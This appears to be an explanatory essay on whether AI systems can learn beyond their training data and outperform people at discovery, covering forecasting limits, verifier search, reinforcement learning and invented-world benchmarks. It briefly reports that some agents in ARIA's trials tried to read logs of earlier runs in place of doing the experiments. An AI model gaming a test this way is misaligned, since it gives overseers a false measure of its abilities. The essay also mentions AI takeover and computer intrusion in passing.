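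Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to excel at work that people can judge on its own merits, such as software or bridge design, but to have much less of an advantage in setting strategy for a company or country. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have a significant advantage over a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers. By the same reasoning, an AI system that tried to take control of the world would have to defeat people who had powerful AI tools of their own.

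Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and lawyers and judges averaged 0.9. Mayors averaged 0.6. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 0.85, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

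The Swedish figures only weakly support this conclusion. Among chief executives, average ability rises from 0.4 in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 in medium-sized firms and 0.85 in the largest, so ability may well matter in the bigger jobs. AI Impacts points out that the figures would look the same if companies had to trade intelligence off against other useful qualities, such as charisma. The data also cover only the range of ability among Swedish men, and a future AI system might be far outside that range.

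AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in chaotic settings, but sees no reason for them to fall to zero. Discovering good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them takes skill too. People are also bad at many things that aren't chaotic.

Another problem is that wealth and technology can keep growing, while the atmosphere keeps returning to the same range of states, which is why a long-range weather forecast can't beat the historical average. A firm that makes slightly better decisions every quarter may be much larger than its rivals in ten years without ever making a ten-year forecast, just as Kelly's gambler predicts only the next game. Barak and Edelman could answer that a rival with a human chief executive would make its quarterly decisions with equally good AI tools. Their argument then depends on people having such tools and being able to trust them.

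### Predicting the course of a life

The Fragile Families Challenge, led by the Princeton sociologist Matthew Salganik, tried to measure how predictable people's lives are. The organisers gave 160 teams data from earlier rounds of a long-running study of American children and their families. They asked the teams to predict six outcomes in a later round, and kept some of the answers hidden to score the predictions. Three outcomes were yes-or-no questions about layoffs, job training and eviction. The others were school grades, the child's perseverance and the family's material hardship. Some teams built models from social theory, while others fed large numbers of variables into machine-learning programs.

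The scores, published in 2020, were poor. The organisers measured accuracy by R², the share of squared error a model removes compared with predicting the average for everybody. The best entries reached about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Simple models with only four variables did almost as well. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) cautions that these scores are hard to compare across outcomes, partly because some outcomes were much rarer than others. In the training data, 21% of cases involved a layoff but only 6% involved an eviction.

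The models may have scored low because the survey missed important facts or included too few families for them to learn the right patterns, so low scores don't prove that the families' lives were inherently unpredictable. A predictor with better data could overcome both problems, but it couldn't foresee chance events that happened after the data were collected. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families in depth to find out where the unpredictability comes from. They concluded that the families' stories suggest causes that may affect predictions of life outcomes generally.

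*Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) applied language models to a different kind of record, essays by people born in Britain in 1958, to predict the writers' cognitive ability and education. The predictions were about as accurate as, or more accurate than, those from genetic data or expert assessments. The findings held among the 1,618 people with complete records, although accuracy varied more in this smaller group. All the participants came from one generation in one country, and the study doesn't establish why the essays predict these outcomes.

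This differed from the Challenge because cognitive ability and education are more stable than employment or housing. Still, it suggests that the amount of irreducible error depends on which records a predictor can use. A system that can read millions of essays may have information that was previously of little use to anyone.

### The irreducible-error argument

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor base their case against superintelligence on irreducible error. They attribute machines' dominance in chess to speed, which they consider irrelevant in most areas. They expect AI to far outperform people in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They argue that in many others, irreducible error is high and human performance is "essentially near that limit".

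"AI as Normal Technology" applies this argument to forecasting and persuasion. It predicts that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. It is most confident about teams of humans, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". It makes the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

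The condition about self-interest excludes many existing tests. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a study that asked some participants only whether they believed a claim, and asked others to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. A system could succeed at both tasks without being able to talk anyone into doing something dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their predictions are imprecise. They aren't sure how much to allow for people's limited patience when persuading, or for people's poor calibration, which means that the probabilities they state don't match how often the events happen. These allowances could decide the result of a test. For example, an AI system might beat a team of forecasters only because events it rates 70% likely happen 70% of the time, while events the team rates 70% likely happen 60% of the time. The team's weakness may be minor and well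 known, but it can still give the system an advantage.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the predictions "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the underlying idea that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.

Even if irreducible error is high, people may not be close to the limit, and a small gap can still be valuable. Suppose a market gives a 50% chance to each of a series of events whose true probability is 60%. Its average squared error is 0.25, while a perfect forecaster's is 0.24. About 96% of the market's error is irreducible, so by this measure no forecaster could do much better. But a gambler with this edge who sized bets by the Kelly criterion would still double his money about every 34 bets. Whether an AI system "meaningfully" outperforms people therefore depends partly on how often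 it can use its advantage.

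## How a trained model could learn what its data do not contain

Even where much remains to be discovered, an AI system gets ahead of people only if it learns something they haven't. Most of what a language model learns comes from human writing, so sceptics conclude that it can only recombine that writing and therefore can't know more than the people who produced it.

### The recombination objection

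Suppose 70% of doctors who see a certain rash diagnose measles, and a developer trains a model on their records. The training penalty is lowest when the model gives measles a probability of 70%. If the model then picks its diagnoses at random according to its probabilities, it does exactly as well as the average doctor, and therefore no better than the best one. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any task, assuming that the model fits its data perfectly and that every expert is equally likely to have answered each question.

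In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind makes a broader argument about new theories. He thinks language models have mastered induction, which finds a rule that fits many observations, and are quickly getting better at deduction, which works out what follows from known rules. But he thinks the way they are built rules out abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising.

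Zahavy's example is general relativity. Before Einstein, physicists had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall with the same acceleration. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which they attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A program that fitted theories to these observations would have had almost no error left to reduce by replacing Newton's theory. Einstein instead imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are the same thing. In Zahavy's view, this step required a physical sense of falling, which a model trained on text lacks.

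Zahavy concedes that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had in 1915, and could notice that Maxwell's constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. He also thinks systems trained in interactive simulated worlds might one day make the jump. He limits his proposal to the physical sciences.

The history shows that fitting data wasn't enough to produce general relativity, but not that a language model can't guess at explanations. Zahavy says that the ARC-AGI puzzles, which give a few examples of a hidden rule, already require an abductive leap, and he sets them aside because they involve no physical sensation. His case therefore depends on sensation being necessary, and his main evidence for that is Einstein's description of his own thinking. Experimenters can test this more directly by hiding a law in an artificial world and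 asking models to find it. Nearly every physicist of Einstein's time also failed to make the leap, and plenty of valuable knowledge, such as a cheaper way to make fertiliser, needs no new axioms.

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, try to define the boundary mathematically. They say a task is beyond a language model if it needs information from after the training period, causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations don't contain, or extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of points you can reach by averaging training examples. They tested this on a short circuit containing diodes. A language model wrote programs to generate the measurements, once from a few basic values and once from the full experimental procedure, and the researchers compared the output with real readings. The generated readings followed Ohm's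 law too closely, deviating by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, while the real ones deviated by about 0.006 ohms. Even with the full procedure, the model's voltages all stayed below 0.3 volts, so they missed the range in which the diodes make the circuit behave unusually.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can't replace a measurement, but a physicist who wrote down readings without touching the circuit couldn't replace one either. It doesn't test whether the model could have learned from real readings. The definition is also partly circular, since a model will obviously fail at tasks that require reasoning it doesn't have. A model may still succeed outside the convex hull of its training data, because a rule can hold for cases quite unlike the examples it came from.

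These arguments are strongest against a model that learns once from a fixed collection of text and then answers from memory. Even such a model can sometimes do better than its sources, and a model that can check its guesses or run experiments has more ways to do so.

### Averaging out errors

Suppose three doctors each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With 11 such doctors, the majority would be right about 92% of the time.

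A language model can take this kind of vote without anyone programming it to. A setting called temperature controls how it chooses among possible answers. At a temperature of 1, it draws answers in proportion to their probabilities, as in the measles example. Near zero, it almost always gives the most probable answer, which is the one most of its sources would have given.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained models on the written moves of online games, without providing the rules, and excluded all players above a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, which suggests that the vote removed blunders that different players made in different places.

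A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did no better than its sources. Stronger players choose more similar moves, so a vote among them corrects less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 isn't a noisy version of one rated 2000. They also warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

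A model trained on many sources can be far more accurate than any one of them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large set of facts and simulated experts who each got only 20% of them right. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the wrong answers varied and the right one was usually the most common. If the experts had shared the same misconceptions, the model would have repeated them. A model can do well even when misconceptions are shared, if people write mainly about what they know. When Abreu and colleagues gave each expert only 1% of the facts but had them write mostly within their own specialities, a model trained on enough experts answered nearly every question correctly.

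Such a model has an epistemic advantage over every individual who contributed to it, but it has no new understanding, because somebody already knew the answer to each question.

### Combining facts

A model can also answer questions that none of its sources could. Suppose one expert knows who Mara works for, and another knows where that company has its headquarters. Neither knows which city Mara's employer is based in. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on invented facts of this sort, along with 80,000 examples that combined two facts known to the same expert.

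The model learned almost all the individual facts. When a question required facts from two different experts, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Rephrasing the training texts in various ways raised accuracy to only 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to more than 60%, because each half of the problem was then a question that some expert could answer.

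The sceptic can fairly call this recombination, but recombination can be very productive. Euclid derived hundreds of theorems from a handful of axioms. A million facts can form about 500 billion pairs, far more than people could ever examine. Nearly all are useless, though, and some suggest false conclusions, so a model needs a way to pick out the few good ones.

### Searching with a verifier

A verifier is a check that sorts true candidates from false ones. It could be a laboratory experiment, a test that runs a piece of software, or a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

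1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance in 5,000. A model that is nearly always wrong can therefore still solve the problem if a verifier identifies which attempt succeeded.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with random moves. The rules of chess determined who won each game, and training made the better moves more probable. It used no human games, so human skill did not limit how well it could play. FunSearch, another DeepMind program, used a similar process in mathematics. A language model writes short programs, a computer runs and scores them, and the best ones go back to the model as examples to improve on. This process produced constructions that were new to mathematicians.

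AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, applies this approach on a larger scale. Zahavy objects that it only optimises within a fixed framework, whereas Einstein had no score to improve. He is right about the restriction, but it matters less for power than for physics, because many lucrative or dangerous goals can be scored, such as making a program faster or breaking into a computer.

### Does the training add abilities or sharpen them?

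Developers use much the same loop in post-training, when they reward a language model for solving mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a verifier can check. Researchers disagree about whether this reinforcement learning gives the model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

Researchers often measure a model's problem-solving ability with pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning raised pass@1, but that the base model (the model before this training) solved as many problems, and sometimes more, when both had many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers an explanation: if every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from problems just beyond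 its reach.

Some recent results agree with Yue and colleagues. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised the pass@1 of the openly available model Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a much smaller model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But in the same study, training for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have levelled off raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper interprets as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

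The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites an earlier project, ProRL, which found lasting improvements beyond the base model's reach on some hard tasks and plateaus on others. The survey attributes many of the conflicting results to differences in how well the base model already suited the task. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), researchers still debate whether training can take a model beyond the base model's reach.

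Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a sense training can only strengthen abilities it already had, but a large enough improvement is a new ability in practice. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will find the solution once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it will find the solution about 35% of the time.

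This is why the order of the problems matters. AlphaZero always had an opponent as strong as itself, so it kept winning some games and losing others, which gave it something to learn from. A language model given only very hard problems may never succeed. The evidence so far suggests that short training runs on small models mostly sharpen existing abilities, but it doesn't show how much long training on gradually harder problems can improve larger models.

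### Gathering new data

A model can't work out by reasoning alone whether a new alloy is brittle if the answer doesn't follow from what it already knows. Someone has to make the alloy and test it. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from such tests while using as few of them as possible.

A language model first proposes candidates, such as molecules. A separate statistical model, fitted to the results so far, predicts how good each one is and how uncertain that prediction is. The system then tests candidates that look promising or whose results would be most informative, and uses the results to guide the next round. Yu and colleagues separate proposing candidates from predicting their quality because a language model's probability for a molecule reflects how plausible the molecule looks, which may have little to do with how well it works.

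After 200 evaluations in antibody design, the combined system reached a mean binding energy 18.2% lower (lower is better) than a language model that only reflected on its own results. In designing molecules to meet several goals, it scored 62.4% higher than the language model alone and 63.1% higher than a standard statistical search. These comparisons are with other programs, not human scientists. Yu and colleagues also count simulations as evaluations, and a simulation can reveal only what follows from its assumptions.

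A system that learns from real experiments no longer depends only on what people have written, so the objection that models can only recombine existing text loses its main premise. The obstacle is then how quickly experiments can be run. In Luuk's simulations, slow physical tests held back even a system that chose hypotheses perfectly.

### Why discoveries come with errors

A model that makes claims it has never read will sometimes be wrong. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) work out how such a model's errors relate to its discoveries.

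The missing mass is the total probability of everything you haven't yet observed, and you can estimate it from what you have observed. Suppose you list the first 100 birds you see in a forest, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once on the list. By a standard estimate, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species you haven't recorded.

Kalai and Vempala applied this estimate to language models in 2024. If s is the share of training documents whose fact appears only once, and c is the model's calibration error, then, leaving out some small terms,

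rate of false statements ≥ s − c.

A calibrated model in this sense produces each kind of statement about as often as it occurs among true documents. About s of its output must therefore be statements it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of this part of the output is false. If 15% of the documents contain a fact that appears only once, a perfectly calibrated model that generates statements freely will be wrong at least about 15% of the time. The bound applies to arbitrary facts, such as the year a novel came out, but not to facts that follow from a rule, such as that 2.345754 is less than 8.754.

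Taken literally, these assumptions make discovery almost impossible, because a model cannot tell a true unseen statement from a false one. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead assume, more realistically, that besides the vast number of arbitrary falsehoods there is a frontier of claims that the data make plausible but do not settle. For instance, if a compound forms with iron and with cobalt, it may well form with nickel.

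Let g be the average chance that a frontier claim is true, giving more weight to the claims the model makes more often. The expected ratio of discoveries to false claims on the frontier is then

g / (1 − g).

If g is 0.2, the ratio is 0.2/0.8, or one discovery for every four errors. A more cautious model with a g of 0.5 makes one discovery per error, but its discoveries are closer to what people already know. A bolder one with a g of 0.01 makes 99 errors for each discovery.

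Uzunoglu and colleagues also estimate what share of a model's output can be discoveries. Suppose every frontier claim has a chance of being true between α and β, and a share ρ of the model's unseen claims falls outside the frontier. If the model is well calibrated and the training set is large, the share of discoveries lies between α(1 − ρ)s and βs. With s = 0.3, α = 0.1, β = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, that is between 1.5% and 12%. In practice α and β are hard to measure, so the formulas are more useful for predicting that a model should make more discoveries when more facts appear only once. A field in which almost every fact recurs probably has few discoveries left to make.

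To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models on datasets in which the share of one-off examples ranged from 0 to 100%. In materials science, the models had to name a material's exact formula from a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and the geometry of a crystal with the identities of its atoms removed. All the test materials entered a public database after both the end of the models' original training data and the snapshot used for the new training. With 16 attempts per material, one model's success rate rose from 21.3% with no one-off examples to 22.5% when they made up half of the training set and 27.8% when they made up all of it.

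In the genomics task, the models were given a 200-base stretch of DNA and had to find the single edit that would change its activity in three types of human cell by specified amounts. Each first-stage training set had 20,000 examples, and a sequence counted as one-off if no other sequence shared more than 150 bases with it. The success rate again rose steadily with the share of one-off examples for both models, whether they had one attempt or 16.

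The trend remained when Uzunoglu and colleagues held the number of different chemical systems fixed at 5,000 in a set of 10,000 examples, so more varied training data probably doesn't explain these results. The trend disappeared when they repeated the same training data three or five times, which made the models worse calibrated, as the theory predicts. Training on genomics alone did little to improve results in materials science, so the benefit isn't a general ability to make discoveries.

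On held-out materials from the same period as the training data, discoveries and errors rose together. On the newer materials, 98 to 99% of the models' answers were already outside the training data, so one-off examples turned some errors into discoveries. This helps anyone using such a model, but the theory doesn't predict it because its bounds assume that the test material resembles the training data. The models also had considerable help, and the one that had reached 27.8% got 13.9% right when given only the list of elements. Researchers had already recorded every correct answer, so the experiments test whether a model can go beyond its own data, not beyond what people know.

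### What a cheap verifier changes

A chemist with 16 suggested formulas has to check them without the answer key that Uzunoglu and colleagues had. If each candidate claim is true with probability g and each check takes c units of work, finding one true claim takes c/g units on average.

| Chance that a candidate is true | Cost per discovery if a check costs 1 cent | Cost per discovery if a check costs $10,000 |
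|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 cents | $50,000 |
| 0.001 | $10 | $10 million |

A model with poor judgement can produce a lot of new understanding when checking a guess costs a cent, but when a check costs $10,000, a model needs good guesses to be useful.

The check also has to be reliable. Suppose a test passes every true claim and 5% of false ones. If g is 0.2, about 83% of the claims that pass are true. If g is 0.001, only about 2% are, so people who act on those claims would mostly be acting on errors. A proof assistant accepts almost no false proofs, which makes even very unlikely guesses worth checking. This may help explain why some of the most striking claims for AI in 2026, such as a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, have been in mathematics.

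An AI system's epistemic advantage is thus likely to be very uneven across fields. It should grow fastest in mathematics, games and programming, where a computer can check a candidate solution in seconds, and in the search for software flaws, where trying an intrusion shows whether it works. It should grow more slowly in medicine, where a trial can take years, and slowest in long-term political or business strategy, where nobody can rerun events to see whether another plan would have worked. Barak and Edelman reached a similar conclusion from how forecasting errors grow over time.

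This unevenness could change. A company whose system talks to millions of people can see which messages they respond to, so it can easily check what persuades people, which a single human speaker cannot. Better simulations could also replace some laboratory tests. Until they do, the people who run the laboratories and hospitals decide which of a model's ideas to test, and they can see the results.

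## Controlled tests of whether AI can discover new rules and ideas

A test of whether a model can discover something needs a question whose answer the model has never read. One way to get such a question is to invent a world with its own laws and let the model experiment in it. Researchers have also asked working scientists to rate models' hypotheses, asked models to predict findings published after their training ended, and trained models only on text from before a famous discovery.

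### Worlds with invented laws

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, often hears that language models can only derive variations on rules they have already seen, however many instruments people connect to them. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes how ARIA tested this claim with five simulated worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each world has about five rules, which differ completely from those on Earth. ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in training data.

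A system called Albert investigates each world by having one language model play several roles. It first explores with three to six simulated instruments. A "theorist" then proposes hypotheses and experiments, a "director" picks one, and a "technician" carries it out. They repeat this until the director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and those worlds had some rules that no model found. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were the newest models in the June 2026 results, which covered only the GPT and Gemini families. If the rules are as strange as Rowstron and Chadha say, the chemistry result alone shows that a language model can find a rule it hasn't read. Outsiders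 can't check how strange the rules are, because they are secret.

The scoring makes the models look more reliable than they are. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept only the best run. If a model has a one-in-three chance of finding all five rules in a single run, its best score will be perfect about 70% of the time. A research group with three conflicting theories and no answer key wouldn't know which one to believe. ARIA also didn't subtract points for wrong rules, so a theory with three true rules and two false ones scored the same as one with only the three true rules. But partly correct rules earned nothing, which may hide some progress. GPT and Gemini models did the grading, although people checked many of the results.

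In early trials, some agents found the logs of previous runs and tried to read them instead of doing the experiments. This was a sensible way to learn the rules, but the test would no longer have measured discovery, so ARIA had to isolate the runs from one another.

In a second ARIA experiment, models had to design a material from 40 ingredients, with a penalty for running too many tests. When the models could write their own analysis programs, Gemini 3.1 produced the best materials on average but used about 159 tests, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. If each test cost $10,000, Gemini 3.1's extra tests would cost more than a million dollars.

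### Finding the right equations

*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) is a more demanding test that used newer models and 80 computer-generated hidden systems in 20 fields. In one system, an agent can measure two populations and control a supply of nutrients. It has to discover that there are also two hidden resources, and that each population feeds on one of them while the other population depletes it. The populations therefore compete only through resources that don't appear in the agent's ordinary measurements.

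The agent runs experiments within a fixed budget and writes equations that might describe the system. A separate program chooses the coefficients that best fit the results. Ji and colleagues then test the finished equations on experiments the agent never saw, with unusual starting conditions, new interventions or much longer runs. For most systems, the agent succeeds only if the equations' average error is less than a tenth of the system's own variation, even on the hardest group of tests.

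These tests catch equations that fit the data but aren't the true rule. Suppose a population's growth rate is x/(1 + 0.1x), where x is the food supply, so each extra unit of food raises the rate by less than the one before. For supplies between 0 and 1, the straight line 0.93x is off by at most about 0.02. At a supply of 10, the true growth rate is 5, but the line predicts 9.3.

GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models each solved 17 to 24. On the 64 systems without random behaviour, GPT-6 Astra solved 39, while a group of older equation-finding programs together solved 14.

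Ji and colleagues also worked out why agents failed. In 268 of the 490 failures, the agent had collected enough data but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, since the true equations passed the tests when the program fitted their coefficients to the same data. Better data rarely made wrong equations pass. When Ji and colleagues took failed equations for systems that GPT-6 Astra had solved and refitted them to the data from its experiments, only 11 of 197 passed. Four agents also repeated 18 of the systems with every hidden quantity revealed in the data, and still failed in 55 of 72 attempts.

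This suggests that inventing the explanation is the hard part, which supports Zahavy's view that language models are weakest there. It doesn't support his claim that they can't do it at all, since the best agent invented the explanation in most of the systems. But the agents had some help, because they wrote their equations in a language that could always express the right answer, whereas Einstein had to find out which mathematics he needed.

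### Slipping back into familiar physics

A model trained on thousands of physics textbooks may have trouble reasoning as if they were wrong. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) gave models everyday-language descriptions of phenomena from three unfamiliar kinds of physics. The models had to work out the rules, restate them precisely, predict new cases and review their own work. Each stage took place in a new session, with only the model's earlier answers carried over.

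Zhang tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three worlds whose physics differs from ours. In the first, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so an object stops as soon as you stop pushing it. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, and the third, called Decay World, has invented laws in four areas of physics. Together, the models passed 6 of 15 trials in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in Decay World.

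In Decay World, the models almost always predicted the right direction of change, but they often got its size wrong because they went back to ordinary physics. A model could make a similar mistake in the first world, where an object pushed from rest with a constant force goes twice as far if it is pushed for twice as long. Under Newton's laws it would go four times as far, so a model that used them would correctly predict that the object goes farther but overestimate the distance.

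The models were also poor at finding their own mistakes. In every world, when an earlier stage contained an error, the model's review reported no errors at least two-thirds of the time. An epistemic advantage is less useful to a system that can't reliably identify which of its conclusions are sound, because acting on the wrong ones can be harmful.

### Asking scientists to rate the ideas

Tests set in invented worlds give the AI a question to answer, but scientists also have to decide which hypotheses are worth testing. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted before peer review), mostly in biology and medicine. They used a language model to extract each paper's central puzzle and background, and filtered out puzzles that gave away the paper's hypotheses. They then had 26 models propose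 hypotheses for the remaining puzzles.

Bao and colleagues invited the authors to rate five of these hypotheses for their own paper. They asked how novel and feasible each one was, how likely it was to be true, and how willing the author would be to adopt it. They received 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

Models that don't reason before answering tended to propose similar ideas. Reasoning models covered a wider range, but Bao and colleagues found no robust difference between their range and people's. Nineteen of the 26 models were non-reasoning models, so the finding about similar ideas applies least to today's leading systems. The judge models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025.

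Every model was less likely than the scientists to propose a null hypothesis, such as that a certain gene has no effect on a disease. Bao and colleagues think this is because researchers seldom write up their failures, so few appear in the models' training data. This is a real gap in the models' knowledge, but it seems to be weaker evidence about their imagination, since a user can ask for null hypotheses, and an experiment that tests whether a gene affects a disease also tests the null hypothesis.

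The ratings are hard to interpret because the authors were judging rivals to their own ideas. They were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, although they considered those hypotheses less novel. They also gave more than twice as much weight to a hypothesis's chance of being true as to its novelty. A model that proposed something correct and very surprising might therefore have received low ratings. No one ran the experiments, so the ratings measure which hypotheses scientists find promising, and these may differ from the ones that are true.

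Even so, which ideas get tested in a laboratory depends on scientists' opinions, and automated judges can't yet replace those opinions. When Bao and colleagues asked three AI systems to rate hypotheses that scientists had also rated, no system's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality. A small model did better after they trained it on the scientists' ratings. In biology, it correctly predicted which of two hypotheses an author would call more novel 69% of the time. Human reviewers of conference papers agree with each other about 61% of the time, though they judge different material. A company with enough ratings could build a cheap filter for promising ideas, but the filter would also reproduce the scientists' prejudices.

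Bao and colleagues also examined 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025. The share of medical and social science papers with no null claims in their abstracts had been falling, but it rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing fits their theory that AI use discourages null findings, but doesn't prove it, because other things also changed in those years. If a thousand researchers rely on the same model, its blind spots may affect all their papers, and averaging the results won't remove them. The team's simulations illustrate this danger, but they assume the effect, so they can't show how large it is.

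### Predicting results before reading them

Researchers can avoid depending on scientists' tastes by asking models to predict already measured results that the models can't have read. Uzunoglu and colleagues did this with new crystals and DNA edits. *ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) uses 45 articles published in March 2026, mostly about materials.

Each model first received only the topic and a short research question, and wrote one sentence predicting the main finding. It tried again after seeing a null hypothesis, and once more after seeing the experimental procedure. GPT-5 then split the predicted and published findings into separate claims and compared them. The final score, called F1, has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of predicted claims that were right with the share of published claims that the model predicted.

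GPT-5.4 scored about 0.70 when given only the topic and question. Averaged over all the articles, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored their predecessors, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at every level of information. All four models are older than those that did best in the tests by Ji and colleagues.

It is unclear how much insight a score of 0.70 requires. In one article, engineers strengthened a plastic with plant fibres and compared a new potash treatment for the fibres with the usual one, sodium hydroxide. Researchers mostly publish successes, so someone who knew nothing about plant fibres might guess correctly that the new treatment worked better. It did so by a significant margin. After seeing the full procedure, GPT-5.4 predicted that potash would be "comparable to or slightly better than" the usual treatment. GPT-5 gave this answer a perfect score, though a manufacturer deciding whether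 to change its process would want a less cautious one.

Several of the benchmark's articles also appear from their titles to be reviews, which have no experiment of their own to predict, and the search for "mechanical materials" returned a study of patients on mechanical ventilation. Lew and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 may favour other GPT models. The benchmark is evidence that newer models predict such findings more accurately, but it is weaker evidence that any of them could have made the discoveries.

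### Models that have read only old text

Sceptics can object that all these tasks are much smaller than a scientific revolution. In early 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious test: give an AI system everything people knew before 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for other breakthroughs.

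According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to pretend that the year is 1911 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge that is only indirectly related to the question. The model might avoid mentioning Einstein and still favor the kinds of equation that turned out to work. Researchers therefore have to train a new model on old documents.

One of the largest such models is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They suggest asking it to come up with later inventions, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter, Turing's 1936 theory of computation and the 1942 photocopying patent, but their announcement reports no attempts.

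One experiment tested whether models of this kind could learn to program, which nobody in 1930 had seen done on a digital computer. The models received a few example Python programs and had 100 tries at each new problem. They solved some, though far fewer than models trained on the modern web, and larger models did better. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, a model was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Applying the idea of an inverse to an unfamiliar language is real generalisation, but it is much less than inventing a computer would require.

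Keeping later facts out of the training data is difficult, because scanned books may carry the wrong date or a modern introduction. Facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany got into Talkie's training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured how often historical models showed knowledge of events after their cutoff dates. The worst rates were 0.1% of events by a strict standard and 0.9% by a looser one. These rates are low, but they are averages over many events, and a single page about relativity could invalidate Hassabis's test.

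GPT-1900, a family of models with about 3.3 billion parameters, has similar problems. The standard version's training data included some text from after 1900, so the developer created a cleaner line that includes *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the basis for the physics reasoning models, had extra training on physics texts from as late as 1904. Max Planck introduced the quantum in December 1900, and *GPT-1905*, a related model with a later cutoff, has learned about his early work. If one of the physics models suggested that energy comes in packets, the idea could have come from reasoning or from training texts about Planck's work. The developer also used responses from modern language models to train GPT-1900 to answer questions, which could pass on modern ideas even if the original texts were clean.

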